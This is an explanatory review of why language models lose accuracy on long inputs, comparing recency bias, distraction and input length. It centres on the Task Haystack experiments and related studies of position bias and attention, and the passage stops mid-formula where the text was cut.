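# Recency bias, distraction and input length as explanations for language-model errors on long inputs

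## Three explanations for errors on long inputs

Large language models make more mistakes when the passage they need is inside a long input than when they receive that passage alone. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for the Claude models, calls this loss context rot. Researchers have proposed three causes: the model relies too much on the most recent text, irrelevant material confuses it, or the length of the input degrades its answers regardless of content.

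This failure can occur even with a simple sum. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave a model a one-line problem, x1 = 100, x2 = x1, x3 = x2 + 46, and asked for x3. The model answered 146. When they put 25,000 spaces between the problem and the question, the model correctly worked out that x2 = 100, but a few steps later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2, and it gave no answer.

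Models can also find text but fail to use it on a larger scale. When irrelevant text extended each input to 30,000 tokens (the units in which models process text), Llama-3.1-8B, a small model Meta released in 2024, could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without error. But its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%.

### How a model reads a long input

A token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI estimates that a token averages about four characters of English text, so 30,000 tokens is roughly 20,000 words. The context, or input, is all the text a model has before it answers, and the context window is the largest number of tokens it accepts at once. Anthropic also counts the model's response toward the window, and several of its models have windows of a million tokens.

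The evidence is the part of the input that the model needs to answer correctly, and the rest is filler. Neutral filler, such as random words or one repeated sentence, resembles neither the evidence nor the question. A distractor resembles them closely enough for a model to mistake it for the evidence. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, made hard distractors by searching Wikipedia for each question and keeping passages that were on topic but lacked the answer. A conflicting statement gives a different answer to the same question. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid sentences such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in long inputs. Another sentence with a different code for the river conflicts with that evidence, while a sentence with the code of something else only resembles it.

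To produce each new token, a model reads the earlier ones through a mechanism known as attention. It computes a score for every earlier token by multiplying two lists of numbers, one for the current position and one for the earlier token, so that a good match yields a high score. A function named softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which add up to one. The model then carries forward a sum of what the earlier tokens contain, each in proportion to its weight. For evidence with score $s^{*}$, Liu writes the weight as

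$$a^{*} = \frac{e^{s^{*}}}{e^{s^{*}} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

where the $s_j$ are the scores of everything else in the context. Because the weights are shares of a fixed total, whatever other text gains, the evidence loses. The exponential also makes a small difference in score count for a lot.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with scores of 9 for the evidence, 8 for a hard distractor and 1 for a neutral passage. Among 100 neutral passages, the evidence receives 97% of the attention. Replacing ten of them with hard distractors reduces its share to 21%. With the same scores, reducing the share to one half would take almost 3,000 neutral passages but only three hard distractors. A real model runs many attention computations in parallel and in successive layers, so these figures show the direction of the effect but are a poor guide to its size.

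Attention scores computed from the words alone would ignore word order, so models also encode each token's position. The score for a piece of evidence therefore depends on its position as well as its content. A model learns to handle positions from its training texts, where a question and its answer may rarely be tens of thousands of tokens apart.

Evidence can be a set of examples as well as a fact. During in-context learning, a model learns a task from examples in its input, such as a few headlines labeled "clickbait" or "not clickbait", without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training).

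### What each explanation claims

In *Stress-Testing Long-Context Language Models with Lifelong ICL and Task Haystack*, Xu, Ye and Ren (2024) tested all three explanations using Task Haystack, a set of in-context learning tasks in one long input.

Recency bias is the tendency to use text near the end of the input more than earlier text. On this explanation, the model fails because the evidence came too early. Either the evidence gets a lower score the farther it is from the question, or later text gets a higher score just because it comes later. Models also show a primacy bias, the tendency to use the start of the input more than the middle. Together, the two biases produce the U-shaped accuracy curve seen in tests that vary the position of the evidence.

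The distraction explanation attributes errors to filler that resembles the evidence. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) gives the most exact version, in which the harm depends on how many confusable items the context holds and how strongly they compete, not on the context's raw length. However, the paper's test of length used only ten trials per condition. On this view, a long input is risky because it has room for more confusable items, and the same number of random words would do no harm.

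A pure length effect is a loss of accuracy caused by the number of tokens or positions, with the position of the evidence and the amount of distraction held constant. It could arise in at least two ways. In the first, which researchers call dilution, every neutral token adds a little to the denominator of the softmax, so enough of them will reduce the attention on the evidence. In the second, the input contains positions, or gaps between positions, that did not occur in training, and the model's computations go wrong even though nothing competes for attention. The failure on x3 looks like a pure length effect, since a run of spaces contains nothing that could be mistaken for the value of x2.

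### What "length" can mean

Studies that report an effect of length do not always vary the same quantity. One is the number of tokens in the input, and another is the distance between the evidence and the question. In the main layout of Du and colleagues, the evidence comes first, the filler next and the question last, so both quantities grow together. They therefore also ran a version with the filler first, which kept the evidence next to the question while the token count rose. Masking instead hides the filler from attention while still counting its positions, so the model reads only the evidence and the question, but they remain thousands of positions apart.

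The effect of distance between the evidence and the question falls partly under recency bias and partly under input length. It is recency bias when a model neglects early evidence because of text nearer the question, and a pure length effect when the model fails even though the gap contains nothing visible. Moving the evidence next to the question removes both effects, so an experimenter who does this cannot tell which one caused the errors.

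Length can also mean the share of the context window in use. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, divide the number of input tokens by the size of the window. An input of 32,000 tokens fills the window of Mistral-Small-24B but takes up only a quarter of the window of Llama-3.1-70B. Once inputs passed about half of the window, the advantage of information at the start weakened, while the advantage of information at the end remained. Two experiments at 32,000 tokens on different models may therefore produce different results even if neither contains a mistake.

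### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the result to expect if one explanation were the whole story. Length here means the token count.

| Change to the input | Recency bias | Distraction | Pure length effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Move the evidence to the end, next to the question | Accuracy recovers | Little change, since the distractors remain | No change |
| (b) Swap distractors for neutral filler at equal length | No change | Accuracy recovers | No change |
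| (c) Add neutral filler, with the evidence kept next to the question | No loss | No loss | Accuracy falls as tokens accumulate |
| (d1) Repeat the evidence once, at the end | Accuracy recovers | Partial recovery | No recovery |
| (d2) Fill the whole input with copies of the evidence | No loss | No loss | Accuracy falls as copies accumulate |
| (e) Remove filler and keep the evidence | Recovery if the filler stood between evidence and question | Recovery if the filler held distractors | Recovery whichever filler goes |

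Swapping the filler at equal length (b) is the cleanest test of distraction, because it changes neither the position of the evidence nor the token count. Adding neutral filler before the evidence (c) is the corresponding test of length, but only if the filler is in fact neutral. Thousands of consecutive spaces are unlike most ordinary text, and Liu found that on multiple-choice questions they harmed performance far more than neutral words of the same length. This weakens the x3 example as evidence for an effect of length alone.

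Repeating the evidence at the end of the input is harder to interpret, because the second copy is more recent but also adds a second term to the evidence's side of the softmax. With the illustrative scores above and ten hard distractors, two copies would together receive 35% of the attention, compared with 21% for one, wherever the second copy was placed. Distraction therefore also predicts some recovery. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) copied a task from the middle of the input to the end, and they warn that the copy changes recency, redundancy and salience at once. For comparison, they also ran a version with the task twice in the middle, which adds a copy without placing it at the end.

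Removing text (e) fails when it also removes the evidence. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, cut the same test inputs to a quarter of their length by two methods. Dropping the middle of each input lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score on BABILong, a test that scatters simple facts through the prose of books, by 0.138 on a scale from 0 to 1. This method left the necessary facts intact in fewer than 1% of the inputs. Dropping only text that the answer did not need raised the score by 0.083. But this second method both shortens the input and removes possible distractors, so the gain alone does not show which change mattered.

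### Why ordinary benchmarks cannot decide

Liu writes that input length never increases without other changes. When a tester adds documents to a question-answering benchmark, the evidence is further from the question on average, more documents resemble the evidence, and the token count is higher. Recency bias, distraction and input length would each predict the resulting fall in accuracy.

Studies that try to isolate the effect of input length can still confound it with distraction. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) describes its design as isolating total context length. It lengthens each input with 128-token segments from other items in the same dataset, excluding any segment that contains the answer. But the added segments come from the same kind of source as the evidence, and some may well compete with it. A fall in accuracy could therefore reflect either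 the number of segments or their content.

A single overall score is even less useful for telling the three explanations apart. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a model since superseded, scored 78.3% on MRCR v2 at a million tokens. In that test, a long conversation contains several identical user requests, and the model must return the response to one of them. The missing 21.7% could be due to the distance to the right request, the other identical requests or the length of the input.

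Zhang and colleagues audited 11 long-context benchmarks and found none that controlled position, filler and length together for reasoning tasks. Simple retrieval tests, in which the model only has to find and repeat a fact, often vary the fact's position. Benchmarks built on natural documents mostly leave the evidence wherever it appears in the document. The audit also found none of seven established long-context tests in the main result tables of Chinese developers' announcements for four flagship models.

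Longer documents may also scatter the evidence more widely. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, found that accuracy fell sharply with length when a question needed evidence from across the input, but stayed fairly stable when one passage was enough. The average decline on a benchmark that mixes the two kinds of question will therefore understate the effect of length on the first kind and overstate it on the second.

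The three explanations can all be true of the same model, and their effects need not simply add up. Suppose that distance lowers the score of the evidence from 9 to 7 in the softmax example. Among 100 neutral passages, the evidence's share of attention falls from 97% to 80%, which a model might tolerate. If ten of those passages are hard distractors, the share falls from 21% to under 4%. The harm done by the same recency bias thus depends on the distractors present, so no fixed portion of the error belongs to either cause. Experiments can measure how much each factor contributes for a given model under given conditions. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) reports that all three models in its test did worse as inputs grew, and that the position of the evidence also mattered. When given the evidence in compact form, the Qwen models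 recovered nearly all of the loss, while Gemma3-12B still had trouble using it.

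## The 2024 experiment that tested all three explanations

To separate the three explanations, Xu and colleagues built a set of Task Haystack prompts that add or remove each factor. Some months earlier, a controlled study of long inputs, *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024), had varied the length of the input, the position of the evidence and the type of filler. But that study was designed to isolate the effect of length, and its inputs stopped at about 3,000 tokens. Task Haystack used inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and appears to be the first study to name the three explanations together and test them side by side.

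### A stream of tasks

The model first reads a series of classification tasks, each with an instruction and a few labeled examples. A series might start with text messages labeled "ham" or "spam", continue with short texts labeled "humorous" or "not humorous", and end with tweets labeled by emotion. The model then receives the humor instruction again, with a new text to label. Xu and colleagues call this setting Lifelong ICL (for in-context learning), a name taken from research on models that learn one task after another and tend to forget the earlier ones. For comparison, the model also labels the same text after reading only the humor task.

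The model cannot copy the answer from the examples, because the new joke is not among them. This makes the test harder than the older needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model only has to find one sentence planted in a long text. Mistral-7B, a small open model, passed 95.3% of the older test, and FILM-7B, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned to make better use of long inputs, passed all of it.

Xu and colleagues collected 64 English classification tasks with fewer than 20 labels each, and used 16 of them for most experiments. To lengthen the input, they raised the number of examples per label from one to eight while keeping 16 tasks, which took the input from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Separately, they raised the number of tasks from 8 to 64 while keeping two examples per label, which took the input to about 25,000 tokens. They always read the answer from the model's ranking of possible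 next tokens, so the model never wrote out any reasoning.

### The pass rate and what it rewards

In-context learning accuracy can depend heavily on which examples the model receives, so Xu and colleagues drew five random sets of examples for each task and put the tasks in five random orders. For each task and order, they used a paired t-test to compare the five accuracies from the full stream with the five from the task alone. The model failed if its accuracy was significantly lower with the full stream (p < 0.05) and otherwise passed. The pass rate is the share of these 80 tests (16 tasks in five orders) that the model passed.

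Among the 14 models, all since superseded, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did best, with average pass rates of about 85%. Llama-3.1-70B led the open models with 80%. Yi-6B had the lowest result, passing 38.8% of cases at 32,000 tokens.

For most models the pass rate fell as inputs grew, but accuracy on long inputs did not necessarily fall with it. Mistral-7B's pass rate dropped from 91.2% at 4,000 tokens to 47.5% at 32,000. Over the same range, its accuracy in the full stream hardly changed, from 74.6% to 74.2%, while its accuracy on single tasks rose from 73.9% to 80.3%. The extra examples raised accuracy on single tasks but not in the stream. Either the model could not use them in the stream, or they helped and the added length cancelled the gain. The pass rate cannot separate these explanations, because each extra example adds both evidence and length.

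A model can also score well by learning little from the examples. With two examples per label, one version of Llama-2-7B passed every case, although its accuracy on single tasks was only 49.8%. Conversely, instruction tuning lowered Llama-3.1-70B's pass rate at 32,000 tokens from 80.0% to 67.5%, almost entirely because its accuracy on single tasks improved. Its accuracy in the stream barely changed, from 83.3% to 83.2%.

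Failures were more common on the tasks that models had to learn from the input. On five of the 16 tasks, Mistral-7B did significantly better with four examples per label than with one. Its pass rate on those five was 36.0%, compared with 81.8% on the other eleven. Ten of the twelve models in this comparison showed the same pattern. GPT-4o was an exception, with a pass rate of 96.7% on the tasks it learned from examples and 76.0% on the rest.

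### Eight prompts

Xu and colleagues looked for causes by running eight versions of the prompt on Mistral-7B and FILM-7B, with 16 tasks and four examples per label. In the table, A is the task under test, B and C stand for all the other tasks, and "A question" is A's instruction followed by a new item to label.

| Prompt | What the model reads, in order | What the contrast is meant to isolate |
|---|---|---|
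| Baseline | A examples → A question | The reference point |
| Random | Unrelated essays → A examples → A question | Against Baseline: irrelevant text |
| Repeat | A examples → A examples → A examples → A question | Against Baseline: length with only relevant text |
| Repeat+Shuffle | As Repeat, with the examples in a new order in each copy | Against Repeat: exact repetition |
| Recall | A examples → B examples → C examples → A question | Against Baseline: the whole loss from the stream |
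| Replay | A examples → B examples → C examples → A examples → A question | Against Recall: recency |
| Remove | B examples → C examples → A question | Against Recall: whether the model uses A's examples at all |
| Paraphrase | A examples → B examples → C examples → A question with a reworded instruction | Against Recall: reliance on the instruction's exact wording |

Recall is the ordinary Lifelong ICL prompt, and A can appear anywhere in its stream. Xu and colleagues made the Random and Repeat prompts about as long as the Recall prompt. They also ran the whole set again with 64 tasks and two examples per label. The next table gives average accuracy in percent for the main prompts in both settings, and for a prompt with an instruction but no examples.

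| Prompt | Mistral-7B, 16 tasks | FILM-7B, 16 tasks | Mistral-7B, 64 tasks | FILM-7B, 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 68.1 | 71.1 | 64.5 | 67.0 |
| Baseline | 78.6 | 79.6 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| Repeat | 77.3 | 76.5 | 67.5 | 64.8 |
| Recall | 74.8 | 75.4 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
| Replay | 76.4 | 78.3 | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| Remove | 71.5 | 71.3 | 69.5 | 68.6 |

With 16 tasks in the stream, deleting A's examples lowered accuracy by 3.3 points for Mistral-7B and 4.1 for FILM-7B, so both models were using the examples to some extent, but they benefited less than they could have. When FILM-7B saw a task alone, adding the examples to the instruction raised its accuracy by 8.5 points, about twice the benefit they gave in the stream.

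Rewording the instruction also lowered accuracy. Xu and colleagues infer that the models found the right examples partly by matching the instruction at the end of the prompt with the identical one earlier in the stream. With 64 tasks, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points for Mistral-7B and 0.1 for FILM-7B.

### Dividing up the loss

The loss to be explained is the difference between Baseline and Recall. With 16 tasks it is 3.8 points for Mistral-7B and 4.2 for FILM-7B. Replay splits it into a part that returns when the examples appear again next to the question, and a remainder:

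$$\text{Baseline} - \text{Recall} = (\text{Replay} - \text{Recall}) + (\text{Baseline} - \text{Replay})$$

For Mistral-7B this gives 3.8 = 1.6 + 2.2, and for FILM-7B it gives 4.2 = 2.9 + 1.3. Replay closes 42% of the gap in Mistral-7B and 69% in FILM-7B. Xu and colleagues summarize this as "about half" and conclude that recency bias contributes to the loss but doesn't fully explain it.

If the effects added up, the remaining loss would be the sum of the losses from distraction and length, and the loss from Repeat would measure the effect of length. Mistral-7B loses 1.3 points with Repeat, which would leave 0.9 of its remaining 2.2-point loss for distraction. FILM-7B loses 3.1 points with Repeat, but its remaining loss is only 1.3 points. Distraction would then have to produce a gain of 1.8 points, meaning that the other tasks improved the model's answers.

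The mismatch is larger with 64 tasks. Repeat lowers Mistral-7B's score by 3.1 points and FILM-7B's by 5.8, although the whole gap between Baseline and Recall is only 1.3 points for Mistral-7B and 0.9 for FILM-7B. Replay closes just 0.1 of the gap in Mistral-7B and 0.3 in FILM-7B. So either the effects interact, or some of the prompts change more than the factor they are supposed to isolate. There is good evidence that several of the prompts do change more than that factor.

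### Replay adds a copy

Replay also shows the examples twice, and a second copy can help by itself. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave seven commercial models the same prompt twice in a row and asked them not to reason. Accuracy was significantly higher than with one copy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly lower in none. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length brought no improvement. They attribute the benefit to the fact that a model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so a second copy lets it process the start of the prompt with the whole prompt already available. The benefit mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step, but Task Haystack allows no reasoning, so repetition may have helped there.

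Other work found no such benefit. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports that repeating only the question neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering datasets. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) found that in-context learning improved when researchers added new examples but stayed about the same when they repeated old ones. But in Task Haystack itself, which provides the most relevant evidence for Replay, accuracy rose at first as Xu and colleagues repeated a single task's examples with nothing else in the prompt. At least part of Replay's gain may therefore come from repeating the examples, in which case 42% and 69% overestimate the share due to recency. Task Haystack has no control like the one Zhang and colleagues used, which placed the second copy in the middle.

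The main results include a comparison that avoids this problem. Because the order of the stream is random, the test task sometimes appears near the end without a second copy. On inputs longer than 12,000 tokens, FILM-7B performed worst when its examples were in the first three-quarters of the stream. When they were in the last eighth, its accuracy was in some cases significantly better than with the task alone. The length and kind of filler were the same, so this supports recency bias in FILM-7B more directly than Replay does. But the evidence is weak, because at any one length only about ten cases fall in each eighth of the stream.

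### Repeat does more than add length

Repeat is meant to test length, because every token in the prompt is relevant and a copy of the examples is always next to the question. Xu and colleagues describe the loss as surprising and suggest that long inputs may cause failures in general, but they say the evidence is not conclusive.

They also varied the number of copies, which they compare to training a model for several epochs (passes over the same data). In this "multi-epoch" in-context learning, accuracy rose at first, then fell after more than eight copies. Harm from the token count alone would not produce the early rise, although the benefit of the first few copies could be hiding such harm. Repeat needs about 16 copies on average to match the length of a 16-task stream, so the comparison with Baseline falls in the declining part of the curve.

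Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline other than length. One is repeated text, which is known to make language models produce degenerate output. The other is that the model may "overfit" to the few examples, as a model can in ordinary training when it sees the same data too often. Shuffling the examples within each copy tests whether exact repetition causes the decline. For Mistral-7B with 16 tasks, shuffling returned accuracy to the Baseline figure of 78.6%. The shuffled prompt had just as many tokens, so length alone does not explain the 1.3-point loss for this model and setting.

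With 64 copies, shuffling barely changed the scores. Mistral-7B reached 68.0% with shuffling and 67.5% without, and FILM-7B reached 64.5% and 64.8%. FILM-7B did worse with 64 copies of the right examples than with no examples. The Random prompts help show how much of this could be due to length, since they were about as long as the Repeat prompts and also kept the examples next to the question. Random lowered FILM-7B's score by 2.3 points, compared with 5.8 for Repeat. If length does the same harm in both prompts, at least 3.5 points of the Repeat loss come from the repetition. The same calculation for Mistral-7B gives 1.1 of 3.1 points.

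Levy and colleagues had already used a similar control. They asked true-or-false questions that required two facts, and filled the input with alternating copies of the two paragraphs containing those facts. Accuracy fell as the copies accumulated, though for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it fell less than with irrelevant filler. Their design has the same weakness because it also lengthens the input by repeating text. Du and colleagues later avoided this repetition by masking the filler.

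### The other tasks can help

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference between Baseline and Random to distraction because the random text, taken from essays by the investor Paul Graham, is irrelevant. But the essays look nothing like a list of labeled headlines, so a model is unlikely to confuse the two. They are closer to neutral filler. Since the evidence also stays next to the question, worse performance in Random fits a pure length effect at least as well as distraction.

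Comparing Random with Replay is a better test of distraction. Both prompts are long and end with A's examples, but the filler in Replay consists of other classification tasks, which resemble the evidence much more closely. If distraction caused the errors, Replay should do worse. With 64 tasks it did better, by 0.8 points for Mistral-7B and 1.7 for FILM-7B. The second copy of A's examples in Replay may account for some of this. But Levy and colleagues, whose comparison had no such copy, also found that text from books usually did more harm than paragraphs from other questions of the same type.

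One reason may be that the other tasks teach the model something useful, such as the format of the exercise and the need to answer with a label. With the Remove prompt and 64 tasks, for example, Mistral-7B scored 69.5% after reading 63 other tasks and no examples of the one under test, 5.0 points more than with the instruction alone. It did no worse than in Recall, where the examples were present, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples per label. But for FILM-7B with 16 tasks, the other tasks added only 0.2 points.

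The gap between Baseline and Recall is therefore the harm done by the stream minus the help it gives, so a small gap does not imply weak distraction. The offsetting help would explain why unrelated essays lowered scores more than the entire stream of tasks did. With 64 tasks, Random lost 2.0 points in Mistral-7B and 2.3 in FILM-7B, even though its evidence was in the best position.

Xu and colleagues also mixed the examples of all 16 tasks in random order, each with its own instruction. Compared with the ordinary stream, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.1% for Mistral-7B and from 75.4% to 74.7% for FILM-7B. Some of the relevant examples would now usually have been near the end, so recency bias alone would not obviously predict a loss. Confusion between neighboring examples would predict one, but the extra instructions also made the input longer. In another experiment, a search program picked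 out one task's examples and gave the model only those. Accuracy recovered to 79.0% for Mistral-7B and 80.1% for FILM-7B, slightly above Baseline. All three explanations predict that recovery, because the search removed the distance, the other tasks and the extra length together.

### How far the results extend

The controls cover two models, but one is a fine-tuned version of the other, so the two tests are not fully independent. Compute limits kept the inputs to 32,000 tokens, a small fraction of the million-token windows now available. Xu and colleagues also published no error bars for these averages. With 100 test items in each of 16 tasks, a difference of 1.3 points corresponds to about 21 of 1,600 items.

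The size of the gap also depends on the tasks. In response to reviewers, Xu and colleagues assembled a second set of 16 tasks with permissive licenses. With four examples per label, FILM-7B scored 72.7% on these as single tasks and 72.4% in the stream, a gap of 0.3 points compared with the 4.2 points that the controls had divided up. Mistral-7B's gap shrank from 3.8 points to 2.6.

The stronger models lost no accuracy on average. On the original 16 tasks, GPT-4o was 0.8 to 1.6 points more accurate in the stream than on single tasks at every length reported, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was 1.0 to 3.7 points more accurate. Both still failed on some tasks. There is no reason to expect the shares calculated for Mistral-7B and FILM-7B, two small models that lost accuracy, to hold for models that gained it on average.

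### Later tests of the same kind

The closest later counterpart to Repeat is an experiment in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026). It lengthened a prompt containing a high-quality worked example, either by repeating that example or by adding examples from unrelated problems. As the prompt grew, accuracy eventually fell below both baselines. This agrees with the later part of the multi-epoch curve and leaves the same doubt about whether length or repetition caused the drop.

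In the same paper, replacing random examples with ones retrieved from the training data cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Using fewer retrieved examples, so that the prompt was as short as before, restored accuracy to about 68.1%. The paper suggests that excessive length may have contributed to the drop. It names distraction as a second cause, and shortening the prompt also removed examples that could have distracted the model from the problem.

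*When Context Sticks* (2026) summarizes a study by Coleman and colleagues of another kind of stream. They chose short stories and questions that the model Vicuna-13B could answer perfectly one at a time, then added the stories one by one to a single context. Performance declined as the context grew. Summarizing the older stories did not prevent the decline, but deleting them to keep a fixed number of stories could stabilize performance. Summarizing shortened the input but kept a version of the competing content, so its failure is some evidence against length as the main cause.

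Task Haystack lacks a control for similarity between tasks. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) derives mathematically how the other tasks in a stream shift a model's predictions on the tested task. In its model, later tasks do more harm if they are statistically similar to the tested task, and almost none if they are statistically unrelated to it. If real models behave this way, part of the loss in Recall comes from the content of the later tasks, even though it looks like recency bias because it affects early tasks. Replay cannot separate the two effects, since a fresh copy of the examples would counteract both. Replacing the later tasks with dissimilar ones of equal length would separate them, because it would change the similarity but not the distance to the question.

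## The case for recency bias

A language model learns by predicting the next token, and in most web pages, books and code the best clues to that token are the tokens just before it. According to the recency explanation, the model therefore learns to rely mainly on nearby text, even in tasks where this causes errors. When someone supplies 100 pages and then asks a question, the evidence is usually thousands of tokens before the answer. On this account, the model would have used the same passage well if it had come last. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023), in *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias in Long Context Language Models*, made this case most directly and supported it with measurements of attention.

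Recency bias is also the easiest of the three explanations to test in isolation, because an experimenter can reorder an input without adding or removing a token.

### The U-shaped curve

The best-known test of this kind is in *Lost in the Middle* (2024), by Liu, Lin and colleagues. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each answered by a paragraph of Wikipedia. For each question, they gave the model 10, 20 or 30 short passages, one containing the answer and the rest hard distractors from a search system. They moved the answer passage to different places in the list.

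Accuracy was usually highest when the answer passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20% depending on the passage's position. With 20 or 30 passages, its worst score was below the 56.1% it achieved from memory with no passages. With only the answer passage, it scored 88.3%. GPT-4, tested on a smaller sample, did better overall but showed the same pattern. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

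Liu and colleagues tested several simpler explanations for the curve. One was that models might treat search results as ordered by relevance, so the researchers shuffled the distractors and stated in the prompt that the order was random. The curve remained. It also remained when they replaced the hard distractors with random Wikipedia passages, although accuracy was higher overall. Hard distractors therefore lowered accuracy somewhat, but position still affected it when the other passages were easy to rule out.

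The left half of the U-shaped curve is hard to explain by recency bias alone, because models used a passage at the start better than one in the middle, even though the start is farthest from the question. Among the Llama-2 models, only the 7-billion-parameter version was biased almost entirely toward the end. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions favored both the start and the end. A defender of recency bias has to add a second bias toward the start or show that the advantage of the start disappears in longer inputs.

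### Sorting documents by attention

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested longer inputs with SynthWiki, a set of one-paragraph biographies that GPT-4 wrote about invented people. A typical question is which city the person was born in. Because the people do not exist, a model cannot answer from memory, as GPT-3.5-Turbo often could in *Lost in the Middle*. Each input contained the relevant biography at a random position among the others. The longest inputs had 30,000 tokens and about 180 biographies.

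All seven models became less accurate as the inputs grew. The two Claude models lost the least, and some small open models failed almost completely. The advantage of placing information at the start also shrank, especially in a version of Llama-2 that the company Together had tuned for long inputs. The remaining bias was mostly toward the end.

For the open models, Peysakhovich and Lerer also measured the total attention on each biography as the model produced the first token of its answer, averaged over all layers and attention heads. In long inputs, the biographies nearest the end received the most attention, and those at the very start received slightly more than the middle ones. But at any given position, a biography received much more attention when it was relevant than when it was not. The attention weights thus contained information about which biography was relevant, even when the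 model's answer was wrong.

Attention sorting uses that information to move the evidence:

1. Give the model the documents and the question, and let it generate one token.
2. Add up the attention that each document received.
3. Reorder the documents so that the most attended one comes last, next to the question.
4. Repeat these steps if necessary, then generate the full answer from the reordered input.

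Repeating the sort helps because a relevant biography near the start is at a disadvantage to those near the end. One sort may move it only to the middle, but the next is then more likely to move it further. Together's models gained little after two rounds, while the other open models kept improving for up to five. At 30,000 tokens, sorting more than doubled the accuracy of those other models. Together's instruction-tuned model recovered most of its lost accuracy and matched Claude-2.

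Peysakhovich and Lerer also suspected that the number of documents was diluting attention, so they tried keeping only the documents that received the most attention. This helped when the documents had been sorted once, but added little after several sorts. Once the evidence was near the end, the other biographies apparently did little further harm. However, these distractors were easy to distinguish from the evidence, because every question names the person it is about. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that with hard distractors, sorting might move the wrong document to the end.

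### How full the window is

Later studies had conflicting results on the U-shaped curve. It appeared mostly in studies with inputs of up to 6,000 tokens and did not appear in a benchmark with inputs of about 100,000 tokens. Veseli and colleagues explained the conflict by measuring length as a share of the context window. They tested six open models, with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, at seven lengths from 6% to 100% of the window. They placed the evidence, a short story, at the start, middle or end of the input. One question asked for a fact in the story, and another required the model to combine several facts.

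They measured the dip in the middle by adding its distance below each end:

$$(\text{acc}_{\text{first}} - \text{acc}_{\text{middle}}) + (\text{acc}_{\text{last}} - \text{acc}_{\text{middle}})$$

They set the dip to zero unless both differences were positive. The dip was largest when the input filled about 38% of the window for the simple questions and about 25% for the reasoning questions. Past 50%, it shrank sharply as the start lost its advantage. In a full window, models tended to do best with evidence at the end, less well with it in the middle and worst with it at the start, as recency bias predicts.

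On this account, both groups of studies reported their results correctly. With short inputs, accuracy is highest when the evidence is near the start or end, but with inputs that nearly fill the context window, accuracy rises steadily as the evidence moves from start to end. A tester who looks only for a dip in the middle of a very long input could therefore wrongly conclude that position no longer matters.

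But the 50% mark is unlikely to be a general threshold. In *Lost in the Middle*, the versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo with 4,000-token and 16,000-token windows had almost identical curves on the same inputs, even though those inputs filled four times as much of the smaller window. The larger Llama-2 models also kept their U-shape with 20 passages. A few of those inputs were too long for the models' 4,096-token window, so the typical input probably filled well over half of it. Veseli and colleagues suggest that the U-shape may come from training mostly on short texts. If so, window size is only a rough guide to the lengths at which the curve changes.

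The position of the evidence seems to affect mainly whether models find it. When Qwen-2.5-32B answered the simple question correctly, it also answered the matching reasoning question correctly 82% of the time, compared with 38% when it got the simple question wrong. When models had found the evidence, their reasoning accuracy varied much less with position.

### Where position bias comes from

Most language models are transformers, in which a causal mask limits each token's attention to itself and earlier tokens. By itself, the mask favors the start of the input, because the first token influences the last one both directly and through every token in between. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a network made only of attention layers, this indirect influence builds up until the first token dominates.

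Real models also have residual connections, which add each layer's result to what a position already holds instead of replacing it, so the last tokens keep much of their own content. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, showed that the mask and the residual connections together produce a U-shape before any training, when each token's attention is spread almost evenly over the tokens available to it.

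An example with three tokens and two layers illustrates this. The table gives each token's share of the influence on the third token's final state. In the last row, each layer keeps half of the old state and takes the other half from the average.

| Network | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two attention layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
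| Two attention layers with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

Chowdhury measured a similar U-shaped curve in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with 2,048 tokens of input. Removing the model's position encoding made almost no difference. Ordinary training deepened the U, and the strongest position went from 100 times as influential as the weakest to about 1,000 times.

But in the untrained model, the peak at the end is on the last token, which in most prompts is part of the question or the instructions after it. The peak spreads over the last 10–15% of the input, where evidence might be, only after training. Architecture alone therefore explains the advantage of text at the start better than it explains a preference for late evidence.

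Position encodings are a more obvious source of that preference. ALiBi lowers each attention score in proportion to the token's distance, so attention to a token $d$ positions back falls off roughly as $e^{-md}$, where $m$ sets the strength of the decay. The Llama and Qwen models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key vector by an angle that depends on its position. RoPE can also weaken attention with distance, but much more gradually.

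Wu and colleagues calculated how this decay trades off against the causal mask. With an ALiBi-style penalty and $t$ attention layers, the most influential token is at a distance of about

$$d^{*} = \frac{t}{e^{m} - 1}$$

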